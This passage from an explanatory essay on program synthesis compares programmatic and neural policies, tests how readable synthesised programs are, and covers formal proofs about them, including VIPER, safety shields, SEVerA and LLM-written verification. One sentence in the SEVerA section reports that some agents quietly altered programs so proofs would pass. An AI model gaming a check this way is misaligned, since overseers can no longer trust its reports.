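Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result for Karel, the language for moving a robot around a grid, in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. Their system, LEAPS, first trains a network to turn random programs into vectors and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get nearby vectors. For a new task, it draws vectors at random, turns them into programs, runs these and moves towards the vectors whose programs earned the highest rewards. Its programs for climbing stairs and escaping a maze got perfect scores on both the small training grids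 and 100 by 100 grids. The neural policies scored at most 0.04 out of 1 on the large grids.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues repeated these comparisons with better-prepared networks. For the racing task, they halved the reward's weight on speed, which made the networks more cautious. The table shows average lap times.

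| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks were harder to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete CG-Speedway-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. But about three quarters of the 13 also finished CG Track 2, 69% finished E-Road, and all four Aalborg networks finished both of their new tracks. The program's advantage on new tracks therefore seems to have come from driving slowly.

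For Karel, the researchers gave a simple network the same limited information as the programs, such as whether the square ahead is free, plus the network's own last action. The table shows average scores out of 1.

| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Network, small grid | Network, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
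| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network did at least as well as the programs in every case. A robot that sees only the squares around it can learn a rule such as "follow the right wall", which works in a maze of any size. This restricted view helps a network as much as it helps a program.

On a third benchmark, leaving a tight parking space, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, but on average the networks solved 18% of cases and the programs 16%.

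Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need a data structure such as a queue, which networks struggle to learn. They tested this on a maze with few walls to follow. A network scored about 0.1, while a search using a language model produced a standard shortest-path algorithm in Python that scored 1.00, even on a maze with sides five times as long. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

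Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) showed in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that the network inside LEAPS is unnecessary. They started with a random Karel program, replaced random parts of it with random code, moved to the best variant and repeated this until nothing improved. This simple method matched or beat LEAPS and a successor system. Because no network chooses the program, it also removes the hidden part of the process.

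### Tests of readability

Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and presented their programs as evidence. Trivedi and colleagues ran an experiment in which they asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve LEAPS programs with three or five edits. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Original program | After 3 edits | After 5 edits |
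|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The improvements are large, but they are weak evidence that people understood the programs. The paper's acknowledgements thank only three people for taking part. The editing screen showed the robot moving and the current score, so participants could use trial and error. The study also did not compare them with people writing a program from scratch.

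The original FourCorner program has more than twenty `turnRight` commands in a row, although four right turns bring the robot back to where it started. A participant who edited it left them in and added a loop that completes the whole task by moving nine squares, placing a marker and turning, once for each corner. This fixes the score without relying on the original code, but the new program would fail on a larger grid because nine squares fits only the training grid.

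Another approach uses language models as readers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 explain a program in everyday language. A second copy tried to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and a third checked that the explanation contained no programming jargon. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's in the best of five attempts.

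Programs rebuilt from explanations of ten ordinary C programs always worked. Those rebuilt from explanations of deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for such code, never did. With 20 synthesised policies for a strategy game, the rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. Adding 10 lines of useless code to each original reduced this to 86.6%, and adding 23 lines reduced it to 73.2%. Another policy picked at random from the same collection agreed 73.3% of the time, so by this measure the explanations of the longest versions did no better than picking a policy at random.

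One rebuilt policy also shows that a reader must know the game as well as the code to predict what a program does. The original gives top priority to training workers, while the rebuilt version appears to let other purchases use up the money first. The two behave identically because the player can't make any of those other purchases at that stage of the game.

GPT-4 may know more or less than the people a program is meant for, and Bashir and colleagues still consider studies with people the gold standard.

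In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used two measurements instead of human readers. They estimated the effort of working out an action by hand from the time a computer needs to choose one, and the effort of reading the whole program from its size. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks, then rewrote them as plain Python without loops or array operations to make them comparable.

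The two measures, time and size, rank policies differently on how easy they are to understand. Decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, do best on time because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a small neural network can do better on size. The best compromise between performance and simplicity depended on the task. It was a small neural network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong. No small policy of any kind solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

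These measurements describe the code, and it is an assumption that they also reflect how well people understand it. In support, Kohler and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations.

### What makes a program hard to read

Length is one obvious problem, and unexplained constants are another. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents readable policies for choosing which job to do next. One of its rules is:

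```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0
then MWR
```

MWR means starting with the job that has the most work left. AO measures how many operations are available, and ST how much their durations vary, so the rule favours MWR when there are many operations of similar length. Each weight's sign is easy to interpret on its own, but predicting a decision requires all five values and some arithmetic. An artificial neuron does the same basic calculation, comparing a weighted sum with zero, so a program with many such rules would be about as hard to follow as a small neural network. The researchers used a language model to explain their rules and left studies with people for future work.

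Learned functions with meaningless names, such as LILO's `fn_42`, are a third problem.

Some programs are easy to edit in one way and hard to edit in another. *Neurosymbolic Models for Computer Graphics* (Ritchie, Guerrero and colleagues, 2023) discusses programs that generate images and 3D shapes. Changing the height of a building may require changing only one number, while turning a program for sports cars into one for trucks usually means changing its structure.

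Even a clear program may use a neural network as one of its primitives, and a reader can't predict that network's errors from the code. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that finds people next to baseball bats in photos and crops the picture around each of them. The program is one line long, but a neural network decides what counts as a bat. In one photo the network missed a bat, so the program left out the person holding it.

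### Asking the user instead

Errors like this also affect synthesis. If the user supplies the correct crops for that photo, the right program fails the example, so an ordinary synthesiser discards it. SmartLabel, a tool by Barnaby and colleagues, avoids this by letting the network return several possible labels when its confidence is low. The tool then asks the user questions until only equivalent programs remain.

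In one example, a user wants to count the transactions above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. The network reads four digits as 3, 0 or 8, 6 or 9, and 7. The user says the answer is 2, because the second digit is a 0. Four candidate programs could produce that answer:

| Program counts digits | Possible results | If the second digit is 0 | If the second digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
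| from 7 to 8 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| from 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

SmartLabel asks the question that eliminates the most programs in the worst case. Asking about the second digit eliminates one program if the user answers 0 and two if the user answers 8. Asking about the third digit might eliminate none, so the tool asks about the second. The user answers 0, which rules out "from 7 to 8" and leaves three programs. A new list with a clear 7 and a clear 8 would then separate these programs, which would return 2, 0 and 1.

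On 112 tasks in image editing, arithmetic with handwritten digits and image search, SmartLabel found the intended program 98% of the time, with an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods, which assume the network's labels are correct, found it at most 65% of the time. SmartLabel assumes the user's answers are correct, so one wrong answer could eliminate the right program.

The user has to know the right answers but doesn't have to read any code. Reading the code can still reveal things that the questions miss. The one-line photo program looks for people *next to* a bat, although the user wanted people *holding* one. A reader can see the difference, but the questions would reveal it only if one of the photos showed somebody standing beside a bat without holding it.

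## What can be proved about a synthesised program?

A proof about a program covers every input, whereas reading the program, testing it and questioning its user check only a limited number of cases. The language determines how much a proof can establish and how hard the proof is to find. In a typed DSL, some proofs can be completed before the search begins and apply to every program in the language.

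### What the types already prove

A well-typed program in the toy language can never sort a number. If it has type `list` and receives a list of whole numbers, it either returns a list of whole numbers or stops because `head` received an empty list.

The proof requires one check per primitive. `sort` returns a list whenever it receives one, `add` returns an integer whenever it receives two, and similar checks cover the other seven. A larger program applies a primitive to smaller programs, so if those return values of the right type, it does too. By induction, the nine checks cover all of the infinitely many programs in the language, regardless of which network generated them.

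Types still don't distinguish `sort x` from `reverse x`, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the user intended.

An earlier example showed that a list program can output only numbers from its input. Induction can also prove that no list program's output is longer than its input, because `sort` and `reverse` keep the length of a list and `take` never increases it. So no program the search returns can fill a computer's memory with an enormous list.

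### What a restricted language adds

The toy language has no loops or recursion, so each node of a syntax tree runs at most once and every program stops. By contrast, no algorithm can determine for every Python program whether it stops. The slowest primitive in the toy language, `sort`, needs roughly n log n steps for a list of n elements, so a program with k nodes needs at most about k times as many.

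If a program accepts only finitely many inputs, checking its output on every one can prove it correct. A computer can instantly test all 1,111 lists of up to three digits, but there are about 8 × 10^28 lists of three 32-bit integers, which is too many to test.

A logic solver can handle such large or infinite sets if the program uses only linear arithmetic, which means adding numbers, comparing them and multiplying them by constants. Suppose a program returns 2a − 3 if a > 5 and 0 otherwise, and we want to prove that it never returns a negative number. The solver looks for a counterexample, here a number a with a > 5 and 2a − 3 < 0. None exists, so the claim holds for every input. If the condition were a > 1, the solver could return a = 1.2, for which the result is −0.6.

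A solver can always decide linear formulas, given enough time, but no algorithm can settle every claim about programs that multiply two unknown whole numbers. AGDecode's checks of C code, for example, often timed out.

### A proof about one program

The claim is that `take 1 (sort x)` never returns more than one element. The proof needs a definition of `take`, in which `h, t` stands for a list with first element h and remainder t:

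```
take n []      = []
take n (h, t)  = []                     if n ≤ 0
take n (h, t)  = h, (take (n − 1) t)    if n > 0
```

It is easier to prove something more general, that `take n l` has at most n elements whenever n is 0 or more. The proof is by induction on the length of l:

1. If l is empty, the result has no elements.
2. If l is not empty and n is 0, the result again has no elements.
3. If l is not empty and n is positive, the result is h followed by `take (n − 1) t`. Since t is shorter than l, the second part has at most n − 1 elements, and h brings the total to at most n.

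Setting n to 1 and l to `sort x` gives the claim.

This proof uses only one fact about `sort`, that it returns a list, so it works equally well for `take 1 (reverse x)`. Even `take 0 x`, which always returns an empty list, satisfies the claim. Proving that the program returns the smallest number requires two more facts about `sort`: it keeps exactly the elements it receives, and it puts them in ascending order. The smallest number in x must then be in the sorted list, and nothing before it can be larger, so the first element equals it. This argument fails for `reverse`, which does not sort the list.

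### Checking a controller with a solver

Solvers can find proofs like these automatically for some control policies. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has already learned a task. VIPER collects examples much as Verma and colleagues' search for driving programs does, but gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. On Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while the same method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

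The most complete proof concerns a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played 50 test games perfectly. The researchers wanted to prove that it never loses:

1. The ball's vertical speed is always at least 1 and the screen is 20 units high. A ball that starts in the upper half therefore either returns there within 40 steps or has got past the paddle.
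2. If every such ball returns, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.
3. The ball moves in straight lines, and each test in the tree compares one number with a constant. The claim about 40 steps is therefore a large formula of linear inequalities, which the solver Z3 can check.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

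| Task | Tree | What the software proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes, plus the repair | It never loses | under 5 s |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay still | 3 nodes | The system returns to balance from any starting point very close to it | 3.9 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How much a game state can change before the tree changes its action | under 2.9 s per state |

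The pole results hold only for the approximate physics that the solver used. The researchers couldn't prove that the tree wins at Atari Pong because they had no formula for how the game behaves.

The Atari Pong check was also run on a neural network using Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four game states and had not finished a fifth after an hour. It measured the safe distance to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the check on the tree.

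The difference comes from the number of cases. A tree with 769 nodes divides all possible inputs into 385 regions and assigns one action to each, so software can check the regions one by one. In the networks that Reluplex handles, each unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Many of them can't occur, but Reluplex has to work out which.

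A tree that is easy to check can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't themselves work through the calculations in VIPER's deep trees.

### Finding the program and its proof together

VIPER finds a policy first and checks it afterwards. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use the outcome of the check to guide the search. Their language has only formulas made of addition and multiplication, and conditions that switch between them. To keep a pendulum upright, for example, the search copied a neural network with the program

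```
force = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × speed
```

The proof uses a formula E that gives every state of the system a number and meets three conditions:

```
E(s) > 0       for every unsafe state s
E(s) ≤ 0       for every starting state s
E(s′) ≤ E(s)   whenever the program takes the system from s to s′
```

The value of E starts at 0 or below and never rises, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. The user chooses the form of E, such as a polynomial of degree at most 4, and a solver searches for suitable coefficients.

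If it finds none, the software picks one starting state and tries again with a smaller region around it, halving the region until it finds a program and a proof. It then picks a starting state that no proof covers yet and repeats the process. The result is a single program with one branch for each region. With a stricter limit on how far the pendulum may swing, the program needed three branches.

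This proof covers the program but not the network it imitates, which may behave differently. The program therefore serves as a shield while the network controls the system. Before each action, the software predicts the next state. If that state is within the proven region, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program chooses the action.

They tested this on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The network alone broke the safety rule on eight of them, and the shield prevented every violation. Here are five of the eight:

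| System | Network's failures without shield | Times the shield stepped in | Time to find program and proof | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 67 s | 6% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 1,107 s | 10% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 185 s | 5% |
| Eight cars in a row | 40 | 1,080 | 1,217 s | 6% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 618 s | 21% |

Even for the oscillator, the shield replaced fewer than 2% of the network's actions. The program alone would have been safe but slower. The self-driving car took an average of 514 steps to reach a steady state under the program and 146 under the shielded network.

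The method depends on a good choice of E. For the pendulum, the solver found no proof of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the eight cars, degree 8 was too hard. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of each system that advances in steps of a hundredth of a second. Zhu and colleagues warn that their simple way of calculating these steps can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems.

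### Programs that call a language model

A shield keeps an unverified network inside a verified program. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which here means programs that call language models and other tools to do a task. A language model writes the agent, and the system then trains the models that the agent calls, so a useful proof must still hold after those models change.

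SEVerA attaches a contract to each model call, which is a condition that the output must meet. Suppose an agent in the toy setting asks a model to sort a list. The contract could require the same elements in ascending order. The software then works like this:

1. The model proposes an answer, and ordinary code checks it against the contract.
2. If the answer fails, the model proposes another.
3. If the attempts run out, the software returns the result of a fallback, such as `sort x`, that provably meets the contract.

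The rest of the program can rely on the contract without assuming anything about the model. The agent is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier proves that the whole program meets the user's specification for every valid input and every setting of the models' parameters. Further training can make the agent more useful but can't invalidate the proof.

When asked to add the annotations that a verifier needs to prove a program correct, some agents have quietly changed the program to make the proof easier. SEVerA's specification also prevents this by requiring the program to stay the same apart from its annotations.

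On a benchmark of such tasks, SEVerA's agents succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best earlier system. On word problems that require a symbolic formula, SEVerA got 66.0% right, compared with 44.7% for the best constrained-decoding method. On simulated airline customer service, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B passed 52.6% of the tasks, more than an earlier rule-enforcing agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of SEVerA's agents broke their specifications, so the failures on the remaining 34% of formulas and 47% of airline tasks were ones that the specifications allow. For example, a formula can be well-formed but wrong. Banerjee and colleagues observe that many agents that meet a specification are useless for the task.

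Contracts work only where code can check the answer. For the photo program that looked for baseball bats, no checker can confirm that the network found every bat. A proof would have to assume that the network is right, or cover only what the program does with the network's answers.

### Proofs for ordinary code

The restricted languages of all these systems make proofs easier. Proofs about general-purpose code used to take far more work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models would reduce this work, because a model's invalid proofs do no harm if a small, trusted checker rejects them all.

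Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) strongly supported that prediction in October 2026. In a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software on large numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they total 180 million lines.

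Other teams have proved properties that come closer to what users want. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that proved key security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and define what the machine code does.

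Both projects worked on compiled code. The security company Zellic also did so, with an ordinary Linux program for x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that this way the proof doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler, and one model of the processor works for programs written in many languages.

### What a small language still offers

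The no-crash proofs cover 239 test programs. Nine short checks give roughly the same guarantee for every toy program, apart from `head` on an empty list. The toy language has an advantage in this comparison, because its proof assumes that the software running the programs is correct, while Claude's proofs extend to machine code. People also already depend on those libraries and won't rewrite them in a DSL. But a designer starting from scratch can get the same kind of guarantee with much less work by choosing a small language.

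A proof about the whole language is also useful during search. Heap Search tried tens of thousands of programs per second, so nobody could write a separate proof for each. If the language guarantees that every program stops and never returns a list longer than its input, the search can run them all safely.

The answer is also more predictable in a language that a solver can handle. Z3 either proved that the Pong tree never loses or returned a case in which it loses. When a model fails to find a proof about general-purpose code, the program may be wrong or the proof may be too hard to find. In the P³ experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 left most of the tasks from real software libraries unsolved.

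Finally, a small language has a definition that one person can check. Nine primitives need perhaps twenty lines. Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython*, so in practice it is whatever the standard interpreter does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy that interpreter into Lean function by function, and the 613,318 lines written so far cover 16% of it. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. A proof about a Python program that assumes a perfect interpreter would miss all of these bugs.

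The interpreter of a DSL is usually general-purpose code too, so the two approaches can be combined. Someone could use the new tools to prove the interpreter correct once, and every program in the DSL would benefit.

### Where a correct proof can mislead

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to check that the definitions are right. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, lists three things that still have to be trusted: the definitions, the model of the program and the prover itself. Proofs about compiled code remove the compiler from the model but add the behaviour of the processor and Linux. Keles also notes that well-known verified systems have had bugs.

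The tools around a proof can fail too. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer ran a verified version of the compression library zlib on many generated inputs and triggered a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. Checkers can also have bugs, as GreatGramma's published algorithm did.

Now that models can write both specifications and proofs, the specifications are probably the bigger problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to express in Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a study in which 89.5% of an agent's mathematical statements compiled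 but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but a user can check the Lean example by hand.

Examples are the weakest specifications. If the only example is [3, 2, 1] → [1], both `take 1 (sort x)` and `take 1 (reverse x)` fit it. Both also stop on every input and return at most one element, so the proofs above can't distinguish them. In a small language, software can search for an input on which the two programs give different results, such as [1, 2], where the first returns [1] and the second returns [2]. The software can then ask the user which result is right, as SmartLabel does.
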